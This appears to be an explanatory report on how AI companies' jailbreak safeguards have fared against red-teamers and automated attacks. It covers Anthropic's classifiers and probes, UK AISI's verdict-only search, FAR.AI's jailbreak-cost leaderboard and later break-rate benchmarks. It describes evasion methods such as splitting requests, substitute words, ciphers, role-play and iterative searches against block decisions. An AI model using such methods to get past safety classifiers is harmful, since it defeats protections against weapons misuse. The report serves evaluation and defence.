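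This arrangement, called a cascade, saves computation, but if it blocks only prompts that both stages flag, an attacker needs to beat only one stage. A prompt that the probe confidently rates harmless never reaches the second model. If each stage independently misses 10% of attacks, the cascade misses 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. Developers can compensate by setting the first threshold low, so that the first stage sends many harmless prompts to the second along with the attacks.

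Neither company's tests on recorded attacks measure what happens when an attacker searches for prompts that lower both scores. The red-teamers behind Anthropic's 7,000 exchanges couldn't adjust their prompts to the new combination. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe on a middle layer of Vicuna blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests but none of the 100 prompts produced by the search. On Llama 2, a model that refuses more, a similar probe still blocked 49 of the searched prompts. Both were simple probes on older models, whereas Anthropic's probe reads every layer of a much stronger model. Anthropic has since had human red-teamers attack a full system built on the probe and the external classifier, which is a harder test than replaying old attacks.

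## How have the classifiers of leading AI companies fared against red-teamers and automated search?

Much of the public evidence concerns Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Human red-teamers have spent thousands of hours on successive versions and found a handful of universal jailbreaks, which are single attacks that work on most or all of the harmful requests in a domain. In November 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran an automated search whose only feedback was whether the system blocked each message. The search found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers and the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5, for a few hundred dollars each.

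Sharma and colleagues, who built the first version, concentrate on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps and an amateur needs correct, detailed help with nearly all of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, which matches the best result in their red-teaming, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a ten-step process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The real chance is probably higher, since an attacker could keep working on the steps that failed.

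### Written rules and synthetic data

The classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for which content to allow and which to block. The rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. Classifiers trained without the rules on permitted content refuse too many harmless questions.

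A language model without refusal training used the rules to write training data, which consisted of requests in every category with harmful and harmless answers to each. Programs then translated and paraphrased these examples or rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a language model wrote new attacks based on descriptions of old ones. Contractors supplied ordinary harmless questions. When a new threat appears, the developers can edit the rules and regenerate the data. Detection generally improved with larger classifiers, more training data and more ways of disguising the requests in it.

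The input classifier is a fine-tuned language model that reads the whole prompt. It learns to block harmful requests and prompts in which a user tries to agree on a code with the guarded model. Such a code would make the answer unreadable without the prompt.

The output classifier has a harder task. It has to judge an unfinished answer after every token, although the training labels describe only finished answers. Let z_t be its raw score after token t, and let σ map a score to a probability between 0 and 1. During training, its estimate that the finished answer will be harmful is:

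p_t = (1 − ω) σ(z_t) + ω max_{s ≤ t} σ(z_s)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At first, each token's score counts separately, which keeps training stable. By the end, only the highest score so far counts. This matches deployment, where the system permanently stops an answer as soon as one score passes the threshold.

### The static test

Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on synthetic jailbreak prompts built around ten questions about chemical weapons. They removed prompts that failed even against a model without refusal training and set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. On held-out attempts, the attack success rate (ASR) against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone was 86%. With the classifiers, the ASR was 4.4%, according to Anthropic's announcement.

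The held-out techniques make this a better test than most static ones, and some of the attacks targeted classifier-guarded systems in general, but none was refined using feedback from these classifiers. Sharma and colleagues also chose the thresholds partly by how many attacks in their jailbreak dataset the classifiers caught, which may slightly inflate the result.

The classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same methods to the broader CBRN rules, the false positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%.

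### Two contests for human red-teamers

Anthropic ran two contests for attackers, one before it published the first version of its classifiers and one just after, and their figures are easy to confuse.

The first was a two-month programme that tested an early prototype. Of the 405 people invited, 183 were active, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they worked for 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants were offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten CBRN questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six.

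The prototype's thresholds were too strict for a commercial product, and it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The contest therefore showed that classifiers can resist human attackers for a long time if the developer accepts an extreme number of false alarms.

The grading also makes the result harder to interpret. Many high-scoring reports reworded a question until it sounded innocent, or elicited very long answers that scored points by including a lot of material. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. On the other hand, participants needed only half the usual detail to earn their reward, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

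When Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the prompts from this contest, most of the protection came from the classifiers. A model without refusal training had an attack success rate of about 16%, which was low because so many of the prompts had lost their harmful meaning. Refusal training reduced the rate only to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

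The second contest, a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, used classifiers that refused far less often. Anyone could try to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

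Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real weapon maker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Normally, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses those users found. But a week is a short time for an attacker, and Anthropic didn't announce its cash prizes until the third day.

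### The redesign of January 2026

Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could evade the system by splitting a request into pieces or having the guarded model answer in substitute words. They then rebuilt it in three steps, each of which made it more robust or cheaper to run.

They first replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It reads the prompt, then uses it as context to check the answer in small batches of tokens as the guarded model writes. The existing input classifier did this well without special training when given both sides of the conversation. However, a model large enough to read prompts now had to read every answer too, which increased the safeguards' compute use by 50%.

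The next step was a cascade of two classifiers. The first checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to the second, which is about three times as large and needs about three times as much compute. The cascade therefore uses about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the larger classifier on all traffic, and the first classifier accounts for 77% of that. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade reduced the system's compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier.

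Since most of the remaining cost came from the first classifier, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which reads activations that the guarded model computes anyway. After token t, the probe's raw score is:

z_t = W·ψ_t + b

Here ψ_t is the list of activations from every layer of the guarded model, and the weights W and the constant b come from training. They estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations, more than 20,000 times as many.

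A single odd token can produce a high score, so the probe works with the average of the last M scores:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

Cunningham and colleagues averaged scores over 16 consecutive tokens (M = 16). If one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it each score −2, the average is about −1.4, and the text still counts as harmless. Several high scores close together would raise the average above zero. In live use, the system instead keeps a running average, which requires storing only one number.

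The probe has the same difficulty with labels as the earlier output classifier. A harmful exchange often opens innocently, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for rating that opening as harmless. The training therefore gives each position its own weight w_t:

L = Σ_t w_t · ℓ(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t/κ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/κ)

L is the total penalty that training is meant to reduce. The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and ℓ is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong probability. The constant κ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

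Suppose four positions have averaged scores of −3, −2, 0 and 3. Their weights are then 0.2%, 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.4%. If the exchange is harmful, the training loss depends almost entirely on the last position, and the low scores at the start are barely penalised. If the exchange is harmless, the high score is a false alarm and incurs nearly all the penalty. On recorded attacks, probes trained with both the averaging and the weights had a lower ASR than probes trained with either alone, and also did better than probes trained with the running maximum from the first version.

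In the finished system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores helps because the probe's and classifier's errors overlap less than those of two text classifiers.

Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the new system adds about 1% in compute and has a refusal rate of 0.05%, 87% lower than the original system's 0.38%. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the 0.38% came from a different measurement on a small sample. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on live traffic, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the reduction about a third. The intermediate versions refused slightly less than the finished one,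 at 0.038% for the exchange classifier and 0.036% for the cascade. The new system improves more on compute, using 3.5% as much as the older design.

### What the vulnerability counts can support

Human red-teamers attacked all four systems through bounty programmes. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers that meet the same half-detail standard on more than five of eight CBRN questions. They compare vulnerabilities per query because the systems received different amounts of testing.

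The confidence intervals below treat each count as a Poisson variable, the standard model for rare events that happen independently at a steady rate. The last column counts attacks that got answers to all eight questions.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | 95% interval | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 | 4 |
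| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 | 0 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 | 0 |

The rate for the finished system is 3.7 times lower than for the oldest, but all four intervals overlap. If those two systems were equally easy to break, a split of their 14 vulnerabilities at least this favourable to the finished system would still occur about 15% of the time. The same calculation gives 25% for the exchange classifier and 11% for the cascade, each compared with the oldest system. None of the three comparisons is strong evidence by itself.

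Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. Reading the prompt and answer together therefore probably helped, which fits the attacks that prompted the change. The counts can't show whether the probe made the system harder to break than the cascade was.

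Even these calculations understate the uncertainty, because they assume that vulnerabilities are independent. A red-teamer who finds one weakness may submit several attacks that exploit it. The number of queries is also a crude measure of effort. Someone who tests ideas with a script sends far more queries per idea than someone who types them, which lowers the measured rate even if the classifier is no better.

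The contests also changed. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. They paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones. The samples and criteria should have made each query more productive, but the lower rewards for partial success may have discouraged participants from reporting attacks that got answers to only six or seven questions. The systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

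No participant found a universal jailbreak for the finished system in an estimated 1,736 hours. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Participants found four attacks on the oldest system that got it to answer all eight questions. If the oldest and finished systems were equally vulnerable, there would still be a 37% chance of all four turning up in the oldest one, because it received more queries.

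The cascade's bounty programme was a poor guide to what a more capable attacker could do. Participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, nearly three times as many as the finished system received. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

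### Automated search that sees only a verdict

Anthropic gave two government testers, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of its classifiers to attack before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. UK AISI has tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May 2025, including those of GPT-5. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), UK AISI says it has jailbroken every model it has tested.

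The attack it announced in February 2026 differs from those earlier ones because a program found the text that defeats the classifier, without starting from a human-written attack on the classifier. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that starts with easier versions of a harmful request, keeps the changes to the attack text that get more of those versions past the classifier, and works up to the full request.

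The only feedback the search gets is whether the system blocked a message. For the full request, this makes the search essentially random, as Nasr and colleagues had said, because the classifier at first blocks every variation and no attempt looks better than another. With easier versions of the request, the classifier blocks some messages and lets others through, so a program can tell when one attack is slightly better than the last. In Davies and colleagues' comparison, random search never succeeded, even against a simple classifier made by prompting a small OpenAI model.

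The product of the search is a piece of text that goes in front of a harmful request. Although the search can work on a single request, the resulting text also got other requests past the classifiers. Davies and colleagues then tested it on biological misuse questions that had played no part in the search, and scored each answer by the share of specific technical details it contained:

| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
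|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
| Version tested | 27 November 2025 | 6–7 November 2025 |
| Queries used in the search | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the search | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 attempts per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average score with simple follow-up prompting | 68% | not given |
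| Best score with follow-up prompting | 80.4% | not given |

These scores measure how much detail the answers contained, not how often attacks succeeded. A score of 68% means that the average answer contained about two-thirds of the details on the list, and the averages leave out attempts that produced no answer. Davies and colleagues used different questions for the two companies, so the table doesn't show that GPT-5's classifier is weaker. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme.

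The automated search was no more efficient per query than people. It used 660,000 queries to find its attack, while participants in Anthropic's bounty used 695,000 to find four attacks that got all eight questions answered, though against an older system. But the search saves labour, because the program can run without an expert once it is written, and queries at a twentieth of a cent each cost far less than a skilled person's time.

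The companies' classifiers also seem much harder to beat than the simple, improvised one. The same method needed 25,000 to 30,000 queries against the improvised classifier and more than twenty times as many against Anthropic's. This comparison is rough because the requests were different.

### Qualifications to the result

The $330 and $210 cover only the queries. Davies and colleagues spent months developing the method, and they withheld some details that make it work reliably. According to UK AISI, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop people with less skill and smaller budgets, and most such people couldn't have carried out this attack in early 2026. Attackers with strong AI coding agents may need less time, because the agents can do much of the programming.

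The accounts used for the attack were also exempt from bans. A search like this triggers the classifier many times, and Davies and colleagues say this would probably get an ordinary account banned. An attacker would need many accounts or another way to avoid detection, and the $210 does not include that cost. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring for suspicious patterns across many queries as well as judging each exchange separately.

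Davies and colleagues used a simple jailbreak that people had already found to get past the guarded model's own refusals, so the search didn't have to overcome those too. UK AISI says such jailbreaks are much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers. This shortcut was reasonable with the models of late 2025, but a model that refuses more reliably would require a stronger jailbreak, which would have to work in the same prompt as the text that defeats the classifier.

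The attack worked on particular versions of the classifiers. Davies and colleagues attacked the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025. Cunningham and colleagues began testing the redesigned system on live traffic four days later, so the attack probably didn't face the new combination of probe and classifier. Its success doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement in January 2026 that no red-teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak for the new design. Both companies received the findings at least six weeks before publication, reproduced the attack and developed defences against it.

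*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, published in May 2026, suggests that the weakness outlasted that version. It compares jailbreaks on three Claude models, the newest of them Opus 4.6, and reports that UK AISI's attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the latest Constitutional Classifier in use. The lower figure, 23 of 25, has a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 98%, so the success rate is very high even allowing for the small sample. The test ran finished exchanges through an exchange classifier, so it doesn't show how often a probe reading Claude's activations would have caught the same attacks.

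The study also measured how much each jailbreak damaged the guarded model's abilities. UK AISI's attack reduced them by less than 5%. It leaves the request in plain words, so the guarded model has little to decode. The next best attack got up to 84% of prompts past the classifier but reduced the model's performance by 10% to 14%. UK AISI's result confirms Cunningham and colleagues' warning that attackers could probably find disguises that do less damage than the early ones, so developers can no longer count on a successful attack to garble the model's answers.

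### What OpenAI reports about its newer models

OpenAI protects its more recent models with refusal training, classifiers that can block an exchange, and later review of suspicious activity. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that use the model's activations to detect cyberattacks. It also improved the system's coverage of universal jailbreaks found by its own automated red-teaming. OpenAI therefore now uses automated search to help build its safeguards, as UK AISI recommends.

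For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more work into the guarded model itself. The model refused 91.5% of OpenAI's set of jailbreaks for cyberattack requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't include any further blocking by classifiers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes two kinds of jailbreak test. One uses a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, which automated attackers wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training the new model, which helps test whether its resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks. But comparisons with the earlier models exaggerate the improvement, because the prompts were designed to beat those models. OpenAI says the earlier models' lower scores are to be expected.

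The other test is much more informative than the fixed set because it uses adaptive attackers, which respond to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, so the test gets harder as n grows. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too, against attackers quite different from those used in training.

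Both tests leave out the production classifiers. OpenAI says these classifiers make harmful help much harder to obtain, which is plausible, but a jailbreak score for the model alone can't measure how much harder. That score also can't be compared with the bounty results for Anthropic's classifiers, because the bounty participants attacked a complete system.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) provides external evidence of how the layers depend on each other. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra in several configurations before its release in November 2026. One benchmark consisted of requests for help evading biological screening. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused these requests, although comparable versions of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated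 version that refused every request, even without the classifiers.

Every configuration with the full production safeguards refused every request. While the early version was in use, the classifiers were probably responsible for most of these refusals, because the model itself seldom refused this kind of request. A test of the complete system would have missed that fault. Anyone who had found a way past the classifiers at that stage could have exploited it, but SecureBio's benchmark doesn't search for ways past them.

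## What does it cost to jailbreak the leading AI products?

Anthropic and OpenAI each test their own safeguards under their own rules, so their results can't be compared. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same set of attacks against four leading products and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by the same method would cost at least $14,000. All the attacks were static, so these estimates don't measure how well a product would resist an attacker who learns from each failure.

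### One set of attacks for four products

Timm and colleagues collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums, and built a program that can automatically combine them in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 combinations picked at random and 500 specified by one experienced red-teamer, who knew which techniques tend to work but didn't tailor the combinations to any product. The program sent every attack through the company's API, the interface that lets other software use a model, so each faced whatever safeguards the company runs there.

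The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for dangerous technical details without stating a purpose, and half were openly harmful. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, Timm and colleagues tried each combination on eight requests per domain, kept those that worked on at least half, repeated this with 24 requests, and ran only those that passed both rounds on all 72. This screening loses few real successes, since a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing the eight-request stage.

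| Product | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert combinations | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 (estimated) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 (estimated) |

An experienced attacker's first combination against Grok 4.5 would more likely than not have been a universal jailbreak. The expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had also found. Across the ten model-domain pairs for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of the expert and random search had a rank correlation of 0.93.

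Requests without a jailbreak rarely worked on any of the products. When Timm and colleagues sent each one ten times, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer to 15 of the 360, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. The previous Claude and GPT models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, they included at least about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3.

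The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, because the automatic judge missed many real successes. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If that miss rate held for every jailbreak, one would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67%. The miss rate must vary between jailbreaks, since ten reached 75% in biology against Grok 4.3. But the misses still make the absence of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 less reassuring. The judge also checked only whether answers were specific and relevant, not whether they were correct.

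### How the dollar figures are calculated

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on attacking a product by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks gives a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini, or roughly $4 and $5 per combination. The figures leave out the work of building FAR.AI's program, so they apply to an attacker who already has it.

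FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 bought an attack that worked on Grok "across every domain we tested". The technical report doesn't support this, because a jailbreak needed to work in only one domain to count, and none of those found for Grok 4.5 was universal in biology.

Timm and colleagues also calculate a second figure for each domain, for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and stops after finding it. This attacker tries combinations in random order, screens each on eight requests, and tests the survivors on 103. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is:

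cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × D

c is the average price of one attempt, and s is the share of combinations that pass the screening. V is the number of combinations and W is roughly how many of them should pass both tests, so V / W is the average number the attacker must try. D corrects for near-duplicates and is never below 1. The larger test uses 103 requests because that is enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker one and a 20% risk of rejecting the stronger one.

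Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 10% of combinations pass the screening, one in 30 is universal, and D is 1. The attacker then makes an average of 17.5 attempts per combination, and the expected cost is $0.10 × 17.5 × 30 = $52.50. Skipping the screening would raise the expected cost to $309.

The correction for near-duplicates is questionable because it raises the estimated cost when the working jailbreaks resemble each other. Someone who tries combinations in random order needs the same number of tries on average to find the first one that works, whether or not the working ones are alike. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block many similar jailbreaks with one fix.

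The two methods can give very different estimates. The launch statement puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks at $24, its lowest for any domain. The second method puts it at $206, the highest of the four domains in which Grok had universal jailbreaks. Both methods rank the products in the same order, with Grok cheapest to jailbreak, so the ranking is much more reliable than any particular price.

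### What no successes in 1,000 trials can show

If a share q of all possible combinations is universal, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − q)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 0.3%, so 1,000 failures are consistent, at 95% confidence, with any true rate up to about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

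A rate of 0.3% is low for random search, but among 100 million combinations it would still mean 300,000 jailbreaks.

Timm and colleagues use this 0.3% limit in the cost formula. At that rate, an attacker would need to try 334 combinations on average, so a total of $14,200 implies about $43 per combination. That is far more than the $4 or $5 per combination that FAR.AI spent on Grok and Gemini. At $5 each, the cost limit would be about $1,700.

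Higher prices for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol might explain part of the difference. But the technical report gives the same $14,200 limit for every domain without a universal jailbreak, including biology for Grok and Gemini, whose prices per attempt differ. The limit also barely changes when the number of screening requests goes from 1 to 30, although the formula implies it should rise steeply. The $14,200 is therefore best read as a rough common figure, not as evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally hard to jailbreak.

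The limit also applies to the average cost, not to what each attacker would pay. If the true rate were 0.3%, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within the first 100 combinations.

Comparing rates avoids most of these problems. Under random search, universal jailbreaks were at least 21 times as common for Grok, and at least six times as common for Gemini, as for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert's 500 combinations suggest a larger gap, since 385 were universal for Grok and none were for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the rule of three applies only loosely to combinations chosen by hand.

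These results don't cover attacks that adapt to the target. Timm and colleagues left them out of the first version because running a new search for every combination and request would cost too much, though they say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust products. One example is UK AISI's verdict-only search, which beat older Anthropic and OpenAI classifiers for a few hundred dollars in queries. A directed search can therefore cost far less than the estimate for random search suggests. An affordable attack may still exist for a product that scores zero on the leaderboard, since a zero means only that no combination of these 67 techniques reached the mark.

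The leaderboard measured Claude Fable 5's safeguards shortly after Anthropic had repaired them. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted the model soon after its release on 9 June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic addressed the jailbreak and restored access on 1 July, and FAR.AI ran its tests in the week of 13 July.

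### Classifier blocks and model refusals

FAR.AI's test measures each product as a whole, so the results don't show which layer stopped a given jailbreak. Timm and colleagues do report how often the API blocked plain requests before the model wrote anything, presumably with an input classifier. The table averages their figures for the two kinds of request and adds the second cost estimate. "None" means that random search found no universal jailbreak.

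| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 39% blocked, $102 | 1% blocked, $307 | 100% blocked, none | 1% blocked, none |
| Biological weapons | 82% blocked, none | 99% blocked, none | 100% blocked, none | 90% blocked, none |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 6% blocked, $136 | 0% blocked, $393 | 100% blocked, none | 11% blocked, none |
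| Explosives | 0% blocked, $164 | 0% blocked, $316 | 100% blocked, none | 8% blocked, none |
| Cyberattacks | 0% blocked, $206 | 0% blocked, $581 | 100% blocked, none | 88% blocked, none |

Random search found no universal jailbreak in the nine of 20 cells where the API blocked more than 80% of plain requests, but it found them in eight of the other eleven. This suggests that input classifiers provide much of the protection against known techniques. The strongest evidence comes from biology, where Grok and Gemini blocked most plain requests, while both had universal jailbreaks in every other domain.

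This pattern does not prove that the classifiers provide the protection. A company that builds a strong classifier for one domain has probably also trained its model harder in that domain, and a classifier that blocks a plain request may miss a disguised one. GPT-5.6 Sol is also an exception to the pattern. Its API rarely blocked plain requests about chemical weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, or explosives, yet no combination was universal in those three domains. The protection there probably came from the model's own refusals or from a classifier that acts after the model starts writing.

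Timm and colleagues sent only harmful requests, so the leaderboard doesn't measure how often each product refuses legitimate questions. A product that blocked every question about chemistry would get a perfect score in the chemical domain. Claude Fable 5's 100% block rate may reflect an accurate classifier or a very cautious one.

### Hours of expert work

UK AISI measures how long its red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak. The test is adaptive because they can react to what the product does. Unlike FAR.AI's leaderboard, it has never produced a zero. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. The earlier one took about ten minutes to jailbreak and the later one more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

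The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also gives the 40-fold increase, but that figure covers only two models, and Davies calls time a rough measure. The ten-minute jailbreak used a public attack that the team already knew, so part of the increase may come from having to invent an attack instead of reusing one. But the red-teamers had six more months of experience when they attacked the later model, so the hours could understate how much the safeguards improved.

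The time also depended on what the attacker wanted. For one model, Davies's team needed about five hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests that the developer had worked to guard against, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A single figure for a product can therefore hide a 30-fold difference between subjects. FAR.AI found a similar split in Grok and Gemini, where biology was much better protected than the other domains. Times also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to five hours for the latest models at the time.

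Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies deliberately investing in separate classifiers and extra safety training, rather than to models becoming more intelligent. In a contest that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, scores on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. The hours don't separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the training, and they date from 2025, before the current products.

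### Break rates for newer models

More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. Its November 2026 results include:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These low rates are for a single attempt. At 1.4% each, 50 independent attempts would have about a 51% chance of at least one success. The rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, because a single success is not a universal jailbreak.

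Gray Swan tests models with attacks from its public contests, so a new model probably faces many attacks that people developed against other models. This makes the test largely static, although some attacks run over several turns. The published rates don't separate classifier blocks from the model's own refusals.

Contest participants can adapt their attacks as they go. From 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, had any success, and they averaged 133 successes each. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on who took part, and it would have been higher if only those participants had attacked the same models.

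*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, tested eight open-weight models and no closed products. It used 264 harmful prompts, first as written and then disguised with known single-message jailbreaks, which did not adapt to the models' responses. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The benchmark tested models rather than commercial services, so the refusals presumably came from the models themselves, and the results provide little evidence about classifiers.

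The increase varied sharply with model size. The three smaller models, with at most 31 billion parameters, averaged an increase of about 21 points. If the overall average weights all eight models equally, the five larger ones must have averaged about zero, and three of them gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised prompts than to the plain ones. Some may have resisted the attacks, but the benchmark's developers give other possible explanations. A model may fail to understand a disguised prompt, or refuse it because it looks like a jailbreak, regardless of the request. The judge's high error rate could also account for part of an effect this small.

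A product can score well on both FAR.AI's leaderboard and a benchmark of this kind by refusing too much. The testing company Artificial Analysis designed its Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, to avoid this. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. A product that refused everything would score zero on the harmless requests.

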